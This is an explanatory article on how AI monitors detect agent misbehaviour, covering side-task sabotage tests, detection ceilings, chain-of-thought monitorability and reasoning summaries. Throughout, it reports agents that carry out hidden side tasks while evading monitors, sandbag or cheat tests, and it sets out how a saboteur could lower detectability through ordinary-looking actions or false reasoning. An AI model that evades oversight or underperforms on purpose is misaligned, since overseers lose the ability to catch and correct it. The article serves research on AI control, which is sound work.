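# How a monitor's view and an attacker's strength affect the detection of AI misbehaviour

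## What does a test of an AI monitor measure, and what can be varied?

An AI monitor is a model or program that reads evidence about another AI model's work and scores how suspicious it looks. Developers run monitors because language models now edit code, run commands and browse the web, sometimes for hours, and leave longer records than people have time to read. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it added monitoring for misaligned behaviour (behaviour that departs from what the developers intended) to every outside use of the model that involves tools (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

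Whether a monitor catches misbehaviour depends on what it can read and on the model it is watching. Researchers study this by varying one or the other and counting the misses. The evidence below comes from these measurement studies, not from studies of how to defeat monitors.

### One agent, two tasks

METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI models can do, describes a typical test in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026). A model receives a main task, which is a programming assignment such as an exercise from a machine-learning course. It also receives a hidden side task, such as installing a version of a software package that has a known security hole, and should finish this task without alerting an observer.

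The model doing the work is the *agent*. Its *actions* are its tool calls, commands, code edits and final output. Before acting, a reasoning model also writes out its reasoning, called its *chain of thought* (CoT). The *transcript* is the record of the whole run. A second model, the *monitor*, receives the main task, an instruction on what to look for, and the transcript with or without the chain of thought. The monitor does not receive the side task, so it has to work out that the package does not belong in the coursework.

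METR combined six main tasks with nine side tasks, which ranged from copying a line of text into a file to solving a maths puzzle that would take a person about two hours. Several of the side tasks are harmless, but they stand in for sabotage because the agent does something the main task did not call for and doesn't mention it. They are an imperfect substitute, because a monitor that spots an unrelated maths puzzle might still miss a flaw that the agent writes into the code for the main task, where the harmful code is also part of the assigned work.

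Tests of AI monitors are a form of AI control evaluation, which checks whether the safeguards around a model would hold if the model tried to get past them. Experimenters instruct or train the agent to act as an attacker because models misbehave too rarely on their own to give a monitor much to catch, and because the most dangerous runs may be those in which an agent tries to avoid detection.

In the OpenAI study *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues expect natural cases of misbehaviour to become even scarcer as developers get better at aligning their models. Planting misbehaviour also means the experimenter knows whether each run contains it. Guan and colleagues get the same benefit from coding tasks that have no honest solution. If the agent's code passes the tests, the agent must have subverted them.

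### From suspicion score to alarm

METR's monitors give each run a *suspicion score* between 0 and 1, the probability that the run should be flagged. A monitor flags a run if its score reaches a *threshold*. METR sets the threshold by having the agent do the main task many times without a side task, and finding the score that only 5% of those runs reach. This can be far from 0.5. For one pairing of agent and monitor the threshold was 0.12, and a monitor built on OpenAI's GPT-5 missed a side task because it had scored the run at 0.03.

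The *catch rate* (or true positive rate) is the share of misbehaving runs that the monitor flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of innocent runs that it flags, which is set at 5% here. Fixing the false positive rate makes monitors comparable, since a monitor could otherwise get a high catch rate by flagging nearly everything.

A monitor can miss misbehaviour either by overlooking an action or by wrongly judging it harmless, so the catch rate measures both attention and judgement. METR found that monitors often described an odd action correctly and then judged it harmless. For example, the older model GPT-4o reported that an agent had run a tool that searches for security holes, but attributed this to the main task.

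METR's headline figure, "percent uncaught", is the share of runs in which the agent completes the side task without being flagged. It falls when the monitor improves, but also when the agent fails or refuses the side task. GPT-5 failed the side task in 9% of its runs, and OpenAI's o3-pro almost always refused some of the nastier side tasks. METR therefore also reports results for successful side tasks alone, which is a fairer measure of the monitor.

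Two summary measures are common. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the catch rate and the share of innocent runs left unflagged. A monitor with an 80% catch rate and a 5% false positive rate scores 87.5%, and a coin toss scores 50%. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a chosen threshold. The curve plots the catch rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the chance that a random misbehaving run gets a higher score than a random innocent one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

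Two monitors with the same AUROC can catch very different amounts of misbehaviour at the false positive rate a developer will tolerate. Suppose monitor A scores 80% of the misbehaving runs above every innocent run and the other 20% below every innocent run. Monitor B scores every misbehaving run above 80% of the innocent runs but below the remaining 20%. Both have an AUROC of 0.8. If the developer tolerates a 5% false positive rate, monitor A catches 80% of the misbehaving runs and monitor B catches none.

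### When misbehaviour is rare

Suppose an agent completes 10,000 runs and misbehaves in 10 of them. A monitor with an 80% catch rate flags 8 of the 10. At a 5% false positive rate, it also flags about 500 of the 9,990 innocent runs. A reviewer who opens a flagged run at random has about a 1 in 63 chance of finding misbehaviour. For half the flagged runs to contain misbehaviour at the same catch rate, the false positive rate would have to drop to about 0.08%. A test with a few hundred innocent runs could not measure a rate that low.

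Only the mix of runs differs from that of a typical experiment; the monitor is no worse. The figures for this one monitor show that some measures change with the mix and others do not.

| Measure | 5,000 of 10,000 runs are bad | 10 of 10,000 runs are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Catch rate × share of innocent runs left unflagged | 0.76 | 0.76 |
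| Plain accuracy | 87.5% | 95% |
| Precision (share of alarms that are real) | 94% | 1.6% |
| F1 (harmonic mean of precision and catch rate) | 0.86 | 0.03 |

Plain accuracy is the most misleading of these measures. If only 10 of the runs are bad, a monitor that never raises an alarm is still right in 99.9% of them. Guan and colleagues reject accuracy and F1 for comparing models because models misbehave at different rates, so a change in either figure may reflect how often the agent misbehaves rather than how easy its misbehaviour is to detect. They instead report the product in the fourth row, which they call g-mean². A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.25 on it, and one that flags everything scores 0.

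Whether 500 false alarms are too many depends on what happens after each one. They create a lot of work if a person must read every transcript, but may matter little if the system simply asks the agent for a fresh attempt. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes how OpenAI divides the checking among several layers. Probes first look for patterns in the model's internal activity, reviewer models then examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can go through the full transcript before a human responder gets involved. Many false alarms are acceptable at an early layer, but a run that it wrongly lets through may never reach the later ones.

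### Monitorability and faithfulness

A monitor may look for things other than a side task. Guan and colleagues define *monitorability* as a monitor's ability to predict a stated property of an agent's actions, and the experimenter chooses the property. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) adopts this definition and sorts the properties by the question the monitor has to answer: what the agent did (did it cheat on the coding task?), how it did it (did it use a certain theorem?) or why (did a hint in the prompt sway its answer?).

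Questions about why a model behaved as it did are the hardest to grade. A model that fails a test of dangerous skills on purpose can give the same wrong answers as a model that lacks the skills. Experimenters investigate the cause by running a prompt with and without the suspected influence. If an agent picks a certain answer in 60% of runs with a hint and in 20% without it, Bürger and colleagues would infer that the hint influenced at least (60 − 20) / 60, or two-thirds, of the hinted runs that gave that answer. The comparison gives a minimum for the whole batch but doesn't show whether the hint influenced any particular run.

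Monitorability is a property of an agent and a monitor together. Guan and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes out everything relevant in French. A monitor that can't read French fails, even though the information is all there.

A chain of thought is *faithful* if it reflects the computation inside the model that produced the answer. Guan and colleagues argue that monitoring does not require faithfulness. A chain of thought may leave out most of that computation and still mention the package with the security hole, which is enough to raise an alarm.

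Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, looked for evidence of faithfulness without monitorability, and of monitorability without faithfulness. They had the reasoning model DeepSeek-14B analyse code for security holes, then suppressed a pattern in its internal activity associated with identifying a hole. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. This is modest evidence that the stated reasoning was related to the computation behind the answer. A jury of three OpenAI models then judged the analyses, given the code, reasoning, answer and a reference answer. The jury agreed with the human label 42% of the time, whereas calling every analysis correct would have agreed with it 53% of the time.

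In their other experiment, a monitor correctly distinguished answers that an appeal to authority had changed from those it had not, while seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism for the change. This is limited evidence because a simple rule that looked only at the final answer did as well as the monitor, and a mechanism that researchers cannot isolate may still exist. Li and colleagues have good grounds for saying that proof of one property is not proof of the other, but two case studies cannot show how often one occurs without the other.

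### Reasoning as useful but fragile evidence

Before reasoning models, monitors relied mostly on a model's actions. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued that monitors should read the model's reasoning too. The position paper brought together researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and several universities and non-profits, and its endorsers included Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever.

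Its argument starts from how developers train reasoning models. They reward the final result and mostly do not grade the reasoning that leads to it. Training therefore puts no direct pressure on the chain of thought to look good, and an intention to misbehave may show up there even though training has taught the model to keep it out of its answers.

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why incriminating reasoning might show up in a model's chain of thought. The first is necessity. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, the results of later layers can reach earlier layers only through the text the model writes, so a long enough series of dependent steps must pass through the chain of thought, which works as a kind of scratch memory. The second is propensity, meaning that models tend to think aloud even when they don't need to. Agents that cheated had written things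 like "Let's hack", but Korbak and colleagues could not say which reason explained such cases. Propensity could fade with further training, while necessity should last longer. But necessity guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the text, and the incriminating part might not.

The paper called the opportunity to monitor models' reasoning fragile for the same reasons. Heavier training on results alone might let the reasoning drift away from readable language. Developers might start rewarding reasoning for being short or inoffensive. Training the final answers to look good could have the same effect on the reasoning, since the same parts of the model help produce both. New designs might let models do long calculations without writing anything down. The paper recommended that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train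 or release a model.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body, treats chain-of-thought monitoring as one of several layers of defence and advises developers, other things being equal, not to train reasoning to "look nice". In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to put incriminating information in it. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions.

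### What an experimenter can change

Astra and Sol differ in ability, training and perhaps what they have learned about monitoring, so comparing them cannot show which difference made Astra harder to monitor. A controlled experiment changes one factor at a time, and four factors matter here.

**The monitor's view** is what the monitor gets to read, and it limits what the monitor can detect. Guan and colleagues compare monitors that see only the actions, only the chain of thought, or everything. The form of the evidence also matters. Li and colleagues distinguish a model's internal activity, its raw reasoning, a processed version of that reasoning such as a provider's summary, and the explanation that users see. They warn that each step away from the computation can lose or distort information. METR had GPT-5's raw reasoning but only summaries of the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet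 4.5, which made the two models harder to compare.

**The capability gap** is the difference in general ability between agent and monitor. Ability has no single scale, so every study needs a proxy. METR uses the time horizon, which is roughly how long humans take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. An experimenter can widen the gap by using a weaker monitor or a stronger agent. A weaker monitor can be given the same transcripts, which keeps the agent's behaviour fixed, but a stronger agent usually also differs in training and habits.

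**The agent's knowledge of the monitor** can come from its prompt or its training. The agent may not know it is being monitored, may know only that a monitor exists, or may also know what the monitor reads and looks for.

A test can vary **the training that shaped the agent's reasoning**. One kind is *monitor pressure*, which means rewarding the agent when a monitor finds nothing wrong. Other kinds are rewarding the length or style of the reasoning, and training on results alone. The cleanest test compares copies of one model that differ only in this training.

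"Attacker strength" covers the capability gap, the agent's knowledge and its training, because each can make the same side task harder to detect while the monitor's view stays the same. They need separate tests because they call for different remedies. A stronger monitor may close a capability gap, but if training has removed useful information from the agent's reasoning, the developer may have to change the training. An agent can also be strong in one respect and weak in another. GPT-5 was the most capable agent METR tested, yet it often acted suspiciously. In one run, its side task was to install and run a tool that searches for security holes. It ran the command twice and then printed the first few lines of the results, which made the side task even more obvious to the monitor. METR had not trained its agents to do a main task and a side task together or prompted them to conceal their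 reasoning, and it warns that doing so might substantially improve their performance and change the trends it found.

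## How much can any monitor detect from what it is shown?

If innocent and misbehaving runs produce each transcript equally often, even a perfect reasoner can only guess which kind of run it is reading. Usually the transcripts overlap in part, and the amount of overlap sets a ceiling on how well any monitor can do. Knowing the ceiling helps explain why a monitor fails. A monitor that scores 60% is making poor use of its evidence if the ceiling is 100%, but needs more evidence to improve much if the ceiling is 62%.

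### The ceiling on balanced accuracy

The *total variation distance*, or TV, is a statistical measure of how much two sources of evidence differ, in this case misbehaving runs and innocent ones. Any feature that a monitor might look for, such as an unexplained download, appears in some fraction of the misbehaving runs and some fraction of the innocent ones. TV is the largest difference between these two fractions for any feature, including complicated combinations of features. It is 0 if both kinds of run produce the same evidence equally often, and 1 if no piece of evidence ever comes from both.

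The ceiling follows in a few lines. At a fixed threshold, a monitor divides all possible transcripts into those it flags and those it lets through. Write c for its catch rate and f for its false positive rate. Balanced accuracy is the average of c and 1 − f, so

balanced accuracy = (c + 1 − f) / 2 = 1/2 + (c − f) / 2.

Now "belongs to the flagged group" is itself a feature of a transcript. Misbehaving runs have it at rate c and innocent runs at rate f. Since TV is the largest difference that any feature gives, c − f cannot exceed TV, and therefore

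balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + TV/2.

A monitor that decides partly by chance does no better, because its score is an average of the scores of monitors that don't use chance. To reach the ceiling, a monitor has to flag exactly those transcripts that misbehaving runs produce more often than innocent runs do. Statisticians call this rule the likelihood-ratio test. Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture Notes 27* state the same result in terms of errors and call it Le Cam's Lemma. If a fair coin decides which of two sources a sample comes from, the lowest achievable error rate in guessing the source is (1 − TV)/2.

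Developers usually fix the false positive rate, and the catch rate can then be at most that rate plus TV. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) applies this limit to the detection of AI-written text and gives the matching limit on AUROC, which is 1/2 + TV − TV²/2. If TV is 0.3, no monitor can have an AUROC above 0.755, and at a 5% false positive rate none can catch more than 35% of the misbehaving runs.

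The proof assumes nothing about how the monitor works, so the ceiling is the same for a keyword search, a language model and a human reviewer. The ceiling depends on the monitor's view, because TV is calculated from the evidence the monitor receives, including any reference records. Adding evidence can raise the ceiling but never lower it, because the monitor can ignore what was added.

### Two signs of misbehaviour

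Suppose a monitor can look for two signs. A suspicious action appears in 20% of innocent runs and 50% of bad ones. An incriminating sentence in the chain of thought appears in 5% of innocent runs and 60% of bad ones. Suppose also that the two signs are independent within each class, so a bad run with the action is no more likely than any other bad run to contain the sentence.

For a monitor that sees only actions, TV is 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 and the ceiling is 0.65. For a monitor that sees only reasoning, TV is 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55 and the ceiling is 0.775. A monitor that sees both can receive four kinds of transcript, and multiplying the rates gives the frequency of each. The last column shows a case where the sentence appears in only 10% of bad runs.

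| Signs in the transcript | Innocent runs | Bad runs | Bad runs, sentence in only 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action and sentence | 1% | 30% | 5% |
| Action only | 19% | 20% | 45% |
| Sentence only | 4% | 30% | 5% |
| Neither | 76% | 20% | 45% |

The best monitor flags the kinds of transcript that are more common among bad runs, which here means any transcript with at least one sign. The differences in those three rows add up to a TV of 0.29 + 0.01 + 0.26 = 0.56, so the ceiling is 0.78.

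Seeing the actions as well as the reasoning therefore adds only half a percentage point. The suspicious action appears without an incriminating sentence in 19% of innocent runs and 20% of bad ones, so flagging those runs gains very little. A monitor that flags on the sentence alone catches 60% of bad runs with 5% false positives. Flagging on either sign catches 80% of bad runs but raises false positives to 24%. A developer who tolerates only 5% false positives should flag only runs that contain the sentence.

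If the sentence appears in only 10% of bad runs, TV falls to 0.04 + 0.26 + 0.01 = 0.31 and the ceiling for both signs falls to 0.655, barely above the 0.65 for actions alone. The loss is much larger at a strict threshold. With 5% false positives, the best monitor flags every run with both signs and a random part of the runs with only the action, which catches about 14% of bad runs instead of 60%. The general inequality would have allowed 36%, so at a particular threshold it can be far above what any monitor can achieve.

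When an agent misbehaves repeatedly, seeing more runs can make up for weak evidence, but this doesn't help with a single act of sabotage. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that TV approaches 1 as a detector receives more independent samples from the same source. For example, an agent might misbehave either in all of its runs or in none. A monitor that sees the actions from one run has a balanced accuracy of 0.65. If it sees the actions from ten runs and flags the agent when the suspicious action appears in at least four, its balanced accuracy rises to 0.85.

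*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) starts from the principle that an evaluator must give the same verdict on two situations it can't tell apart. It follows that adding a monitor expands what a group of monitors can detect only if the new monitor can distinguish two situations that none of the others can tell apart. Running the same monitor on the same transcript again may average out random errors, but it doesn't expand what the group can detect.

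### How far real monitors fall below the ceiling

Comparing a monitor with its ceiling requires knowing TV, which nobody knows for ordinary agent transcripts. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) therefore uses a test whose TV follows from its design. In the test, an AI assistant serves many customers from one shared system. A user asks for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and the assistant gives the user's own in a clean session or another customer's in a leak. The monitor reads the session and either approves or blocks it.

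Xu used 40 kinds of personal detail, each with a pool of four equally plausible values. For each session, a program draws two different values from the pool and tosses a coin to decide which belongs to the user and which to the other customer. The coin toss replaced hand-written pairs that turned out to contain a giveaway. The monitor sees one plausible value, such as an address, and cannot tell whose it is. Clean and leaking sessions produce the same transcripts equally often, so TV is 0 and the ceiling is 50%.

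Xu then raised TV by making some leaks conspicuous. In a chosen share λ of the leaks, the leaked value comes from the pool for a different kind of detail. For example, the assistant gives the user's delivery address as "O+", a blood type. Clean sessions never contain such a mismatch, so TV equals λ, and the ceiling rises in a straight line from 50% to 100% as λ goes from 0 to 1.

Nine language models served as monitors, ranging from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, all much less capable than the models of late 2026. At a TV of 0 they scored about 50%, the best possible score at that TV. At a TV of 1, a 20-line program that checks whether the value belongs to the right pool scored 100%, while the models averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%. More capable models did not do clearly better, though nine models are too few to detect any effect that isn't large. Several of the most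 capable models were among the worst monitors because they gave nearly every session the same verdict.

Xu next told the monitors to check whether the stated value was of the right kind for the requested detail, and to block the session if it was not. At a TV of 1, this raised the average for the seven models that took both versions of the test from 58.9% to 83.8%, 61% of the way to the ceiling. At a TV of 0, the instruction had almost no effect (50.3% before, 49.2% after), as the theory predicts.

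This evidence does not fully support the paper's subtitle, which says that what monitors miss "is not capability". The models could evidently recognise a blood type in the wrong place much more often than they had unprompted. But 16.2 points of the shortfall remained, and Xu accepts that limited capability could explain them. The original instruction also asked the monitor to decide whether a session was "safe to release" without defining a leak, and a model might reasonably take a blood type in an address field for a harmless bug. Xu limited these verdicts to 40 tokens (words or pieces of words), which left the monitors almost no room to reason first.

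Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) found a similar effect with newer models in a different task. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, AI agents wrote programs that then ran unattended, along with checks meant to detect failures. The experimenters changed the environment so that the programs failed. In an arcade game, the checks written by Codex, a coding agent running GPT-6.1 Sol, missed 69% of the failures. When Codex was told that only a failed check would call it back to make repairs, the checks it wrote for new programs missed 6%. In a task that involved compiling daily reports from several apps, misses fell from 95% to 0%.

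Cao and colleagues gave three open models the same explanation in the report task, and the checks the models wrote still missed between 84% and 100% of the failures. Capability seems to matter here, since only the strongest agent tested could turn a statement of purpose into a working check. These were accidental failures, though, and the agents wrote checks in advance instead of judging a transcript.

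### A second run and a rule for comparing

When TV is 0, better instructions cannot help the monitor, and it needs different evidence. In a leak, the assistant's answer depends on another customer's data, so the natural test is to rerun the request with that customer's data changed. If the address in the answer changes too, it was not the user's own.

Xu tested combinations of two things that a monitor might lack, information and a procedure. The information was either a second run or the user's true value from a stored record. The procedure was an explicit rule to compare the values and block the session if they differed. Every leaked value was plausible, so the session alone contained no sign of the leak. The averages below show balanced accuracy across six models for the test with the stored value and all nine models for the others.

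| What the monitor has | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The session alone | 50.5% | 50.4% (second run imagined) |
| The session and an executed second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The session and the stored true value | 68.2% | 100% |

In the top right cell, the monitor had to guess what a second run would have produced and apply the rule to that guess. Its guess matched the real second run 1.2% of the time, whereas a random pick from the pool of four would have matched 25% of the time. The monitor usually repeated the value it had already seen, found no difference and approved the session. When it guessed a different value, it mostly ignored the rule and approved the session anyway. More thinking can't fix this, because the session doesn't contain the second run's value.

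The left-hand column is more surprising. Monitors that had the user's true address and only needed to compare it with the stated one averaged 68.2%, and one scored 49%. All six scored 100% once they had the rule, so they were able to make the comparison but had not done so. As in the blood type test, the monitors had the evidence but did not use it to reach a verdict until someone told them how.

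Even a perfect comparison of runs can miss a leak by chance. If each run leaks a random value from a pool of four, two runs leak the same value a quarter of the time, so a perfect comparison catches 75% of leaks and has a balanced accuracy of 87.5%. With four runs, all the values match only 1 time in 64, and the balanced accuracy rises to 99.2%. Xu's monitors, when told to compare only the stated value, scored 88.4% with two runs and 99.3% with four.

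Xu also repeated the main experiment on sessions from real server software with a known bug that mixes up customers' data. Monitors stayed near 50% when shown a single session and exceeded 90% when also shown a second run and the rule, so the pattern does not depend on invented sessions.

### Three parts of a shortfall

Xu divides the gap between a monitor's balanced accuracy and 100% into three parts. The *irreducible* part, 1/2 − TV/2, is the loss that no monitor with the same view can avoid.

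The *knowledge* part is the loss from not knowing which evidence matters. Some features distinguish bad runs from innocent ones only if the monitor has the right background facts. Let TV* be the largest difference that a monitor with given knowledge could exploit. TV* is never larger than TV, and the knowledge part is (TV − TV*)/2.

The remaining loss is the *utilisation* part, which equals 1/2 + TV*/2 minus the monitor's actual balanced accuracy. It comes from evidence that the monitor was shown and had enough information to use, but didn't use.

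Xu designed a test to isolate each part. In the knowledge test, leaks always show one marked value from the correct pool, and clean sessions never do. TV is therefore 1, and a monitor given the marked value would score 100%. But the marked value is an address that looks as ordinary as the others, so general knowledge about addresses doesn't help.

| Test | Ceiling | Average score | Irreducible | Knowledge | Utilisation |
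|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked value is as plausible as the user's own | 50% | about 50% | 50 points | 0 | about 0 |
| One ordinary-looking value marks every leak | 100% | 49.8% | 0 | 50 points | about 0 |
| Leaked value is of the wrong kind | 100% | 60.9% | 0 | 0 | 39.1 points |

The first two rows have nearly the same score but need different remedies. Only a wider view can fix an irreducible loss. A knowledge loss needs reference material, such as a list of package versions with known security holes. Clearer instructions or a more capable monitor may reduce a utilisation loss, but the size of the loss doesn't show which would work.

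Outside a constructed test, the split is more useful for thinking about a monitor's failures than for measuring them. Nobody can calculate TV for real coding sessions, and the line between knowledge and utilisation depends on what an experimenter expects a monitor to know. When METR's monitors noticed an odd action but judged it harmless, their view was not obviously at fault. They may have lacked a fact about the action or failed to apply one they had, and it is impossible to tell which from a catch rate.

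### Why a wider view can hurt

Extra evidence can lower the score of a monitor that handles it badly, even though it can't lower the best score possible. Xu tested this with answers that could leak data either in the detail the user had asked for or in a passing remark. The monitors received a second run for comparison. Under a narrow rule they compared only the requested detail, and under a broad rule they blocked the session if anything differed.

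The narrow rule caught 99.7% of leaks in the requested detail and raised false alarms on 0.9% of clean sessions, but it missed 98.6% of leaks in the passing remark. The broad rule caught 90.4% of leaks in the passing remark but flagged 75.7% of clean sessions. An assistant words its answers a little differently each time, so two clean runs rarely match exactly.

A simple model shows why no setting between the two rules works well. Suppose an answer has m places where a leak could appear, each equally likely, and that each place changes innocently between runs with probability q. A monitor that watches s of these places and flags any difference has

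false positive rate = 1 − (1 − q)^s

balanced accuracy = 1/2 + (s/m)(1 − q)^s / 2.

As the monitor watches more places (s), it covers a larger share of the leaks (s/m), but clean sessions become less likely to pass, because (1 − q)^s shrinks. With ten places and a false-alarm rate of q = 20% at each, watching one place gives a balanced accuracy of 54%, watching four gives 58%, and watching all ten gives 55%, with false alarms on 89% of clean sessions. Lowering q improves accuracy far more than choosing the best s. If the monitor compares meanings instead of wording, and q drops to 1%, watching all ten places gives a balanced accuracy of 95%.

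Part of the trade-off that Xu presents as unavoidable comes from the rule of flagging any difference. In the example with ten places and q = 20%, a monitor that flags a session only when three or more places differ scores 62%, which beats every choice of s. GPT-4o similarly did not apply the broad rule literally. It caught only 40% of the leaks in the passing remark but kept false alarms to 6%. Its balanced accuracy was 67%, compared with an average of 57% under the broad rule.

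Cao and colleagues ran into the same problem when they asked Codex for a monitor with broad coverage, one that recorded every kind of object in the arcade game and the range of every number. It missed no failures but raised an alarm in 99.8% of the episodes in which nothing had changed. When the researchers instead added 32 randomly chosen statistics to the agents' existing checks and compared each with its usual range, misses in the game fell from about half to 4% and false alarms barely rose, so breadth itself was not the cause of the problem.

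A longer transcript can also make detection worse by surrounding the evidence with irrelevant material. Xu placed the stated value in the middle of working sessions of 2 to 64 turns and gave the monitors a second run and the comparison rule. Five of the seven models held steady or improved as the sessions got longer. The other two lost up to 39 points, and their scores on short sessions did not predict the drop.

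### From data leaks to sabotage

The ceiling applies to sabotage as well as leaks, because its proof doesn't depend on the type of misbehaviour. Xu's percentages generalize much less well. Xu also tried the second run and the comparison rule on sycophancy, in which a model's verdict follows the user's stated opinion. Like a leak, sycophancy shows up when changing one input changes the answer. The average score was 83.9%, not far below the 90.0% for leaks, but individual models ranged from 50% to 100%. GPT-4o mini, which had scored in the high nineties on leaks, scored at chance, and the rule lowered GPT-4o's score from 99% to 89%. Because the method transferred so unevenly between two problems with the same structure, a developer can't assume it will work on sabotage.

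Many acts of sabotage are also easier to see in a single run than a plausible leak. For example, an agent that installs a package with a known security hole leaves the package's name in the record of its commands. A monitor that reads the commands then has evidence of the sabotage, so the irreducible loss may be small and the knowledge and utilisation losses may matter more.

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is closer to the plausible leak. Mahran proves that if an able model imitates a weaker one exactly, no evaluator can detect it from behaviour alone. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found that reviewers could not reliably tell models trained to underperform from benign ones. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the underperformers' full ability, but it sometimes improved benign models too. Xu did not test sandbagging and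 describes the connection as an analogy.

The biggest difference is that a saboteur can influence TV. In Xu's test, a program sets λ in advance, and the assistant that leaks an address isn't trying to avoid detection. A saboteur can favour acts that resemble ordinary work, which makes the two kinds of transcript more alike and lowers the ceiling. It may have to give up some side tasks, because some kinds of damage require conspicuous steps. A ceiling estimated from one attacker's runs therefore doesn't hold for a more careful attacker.

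A second run is also a weaker tool against sabotage. The rate of innocent variation is high because two honest attempts at a long programming task differ in hundreds of ways. An agent might also recognise the repeat as a test and behave well in it. Xu concedes that, even for leaks, a comparison certifies only the runs that the monitor compared, not how the system would behave elsewhere.

Mahran's theory suggests looking for better evidence in sources that the agent cannot influence. Suppose an agent fully controls its written reasoning but has no influence over the monitor's other sources, such as a system log. The agent can then use false reasoning to mislead the monitor only about things that the log leaves open. If the log shows that the agent installed a package, the agent could lie about why it did so, but it could not convincingly deny the installation. This protection requires the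 monitor to check the reasoning against the log, and it fails if the agent can alter the log.

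## What does a monitor gain from reading the agent's reasoning?

An agent's reasoning can reveal its plan before the agent carries it out. But the agent writes this evidence itself. Some of it may also repeat what the monitor could learn from the prompt or the actions, so the gain depends on what else the monitor can see.

### From no coverage to internal activations

Li and colleagues rank four kinds of evidence as *access tiers*, from the model's internal computation (Tier I) to the explanation that users see (Tier IV). Researchers study the computation through the model's *activations*, the numbers it calculates while processing text. The tiers leave out an agent's actions, so the table below adds them.

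| View | What it can contain | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| No coverage | Nothing | The whole run, so even a perfect monitor misses any misbehaviour in it |
| Final output, including any explanation to the user (Tier IV) | The finished code or answer | Steps along the way, such as a file that the agent changed and then restored |
| Actions | Commands, tool calls and edits | Plans that the agent dropped, and its reasons for an ambiguous step |
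| Summarised reasoning (Tier III) | The main line of thought, as a summariser words it | Doubts, false starts and exact wording |
| Raw reasoning (Tier II) | Plans, doubts and reactions as the agent wrote them | Unwritten computation, and what the agent went on to do |
| Full transcript | The task, raw reasoning, actions, tool results and output | Unwritten computation, and effects outside the record |
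| Internal activations (Tier I) | Signs of computation that the agent never put into words | A readable meaning, unless someone builds a tool to extract it |

The order is only a rough guide to usefulness. A wider view can't lower a monitor's best possible accuracy if it includes everything in the narrower view, as a full transcript includes the actions. Raw reasoning doesn't include the actions, so either the reasoning or the actions could be better evidence.

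A monitor needs a *probe* to read activations: a small classifier trained to recognise a pattern in them. Li and colleagues trained probes to tell whether DeepSeek-14B's analysis of a program included certain steps, such as identifying a security hole. The probes achieved AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.98, but classifiers that read only the text did about as well. The comparison favoured the text, because the labels recorded whether each step appeared in the written reasoning. Activations would be more useful for detecting something the model had not written down.

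A monitor can learn much more from a model's raw reasoning than from its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) looked at cases in which a misleading hint had influenced a model. A monitor that reads only the answer would miss 55.4% of the cases in which the model acknowledges the hint's influence in its reasoning. The model acknowledged the influence only in its answer 0.5% of the time. In 11.8% of the influenced cases, the model acknowledged the hint in neither place, so a monitor would have needed other evidence, perhaps from activations.

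### What a summary removes and adds

Providers summarise reasoning to spare users a long text and to avoid leaking sensitive material, according to *When the Chain Breaks* (2026). OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) adds that a chain of thought left unrestricted to keep it useful for monitoring may contain text unfit for users. A separate model can write a clean version for users while the developer's monitor reads the original.

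Anyone else who runs a monitor may get only the cleaned-up version of the agent's reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) records what three large providers offered in May 2026. Anthropic's interface could return the full reasoning, a summary or no reasoning, and it returned none by default for the Fable and Mythos models. Google showed the reasoning in its own console but gave programs an encrypted record. OpenAI returned summaries and a count of the hidden tokens.

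Li and colleagues warn that a summary may remove hedging, backtracking and self-correction, which a monitor would need to judge how confident the model was. It may also make the reasoning look more coherent than it was, or add unsupported claims. For example, an agent might notice that an old version of a package is unsafe, hesitate, and install it anyway. The summary "Chose a compatible package version" would describe the result accurately but omit that the agent knew the version was unsafe. A summariser could also add an innocent reason that the agent never considered. Li and colleagues did not measure how often any of this happens.

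A monitor that reads summaries of the agent's reasoning sometimes receives an empty one and can then judge only the output. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested OpenAI models on cases from the European Court of Human Rights under three prompt settings. The summaries were empty in 50%, 20% and 7% of cases, although the hidden reasoning ran to between 1,700 and 3,500 tokens.

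### The gain over the prompt alone

A prompt can already give a monitor some idea of whether a run will go wrong. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, therefore measure what the reasoning adds to it. They use four symbols:

- X is the prompt.
- Z is the chain of thought that the model writes after reading X.
- O is the output that the model produces from X and Z.
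- Y is the property of interest, such as whether the code cheats on its tests. It depends only on X and O.

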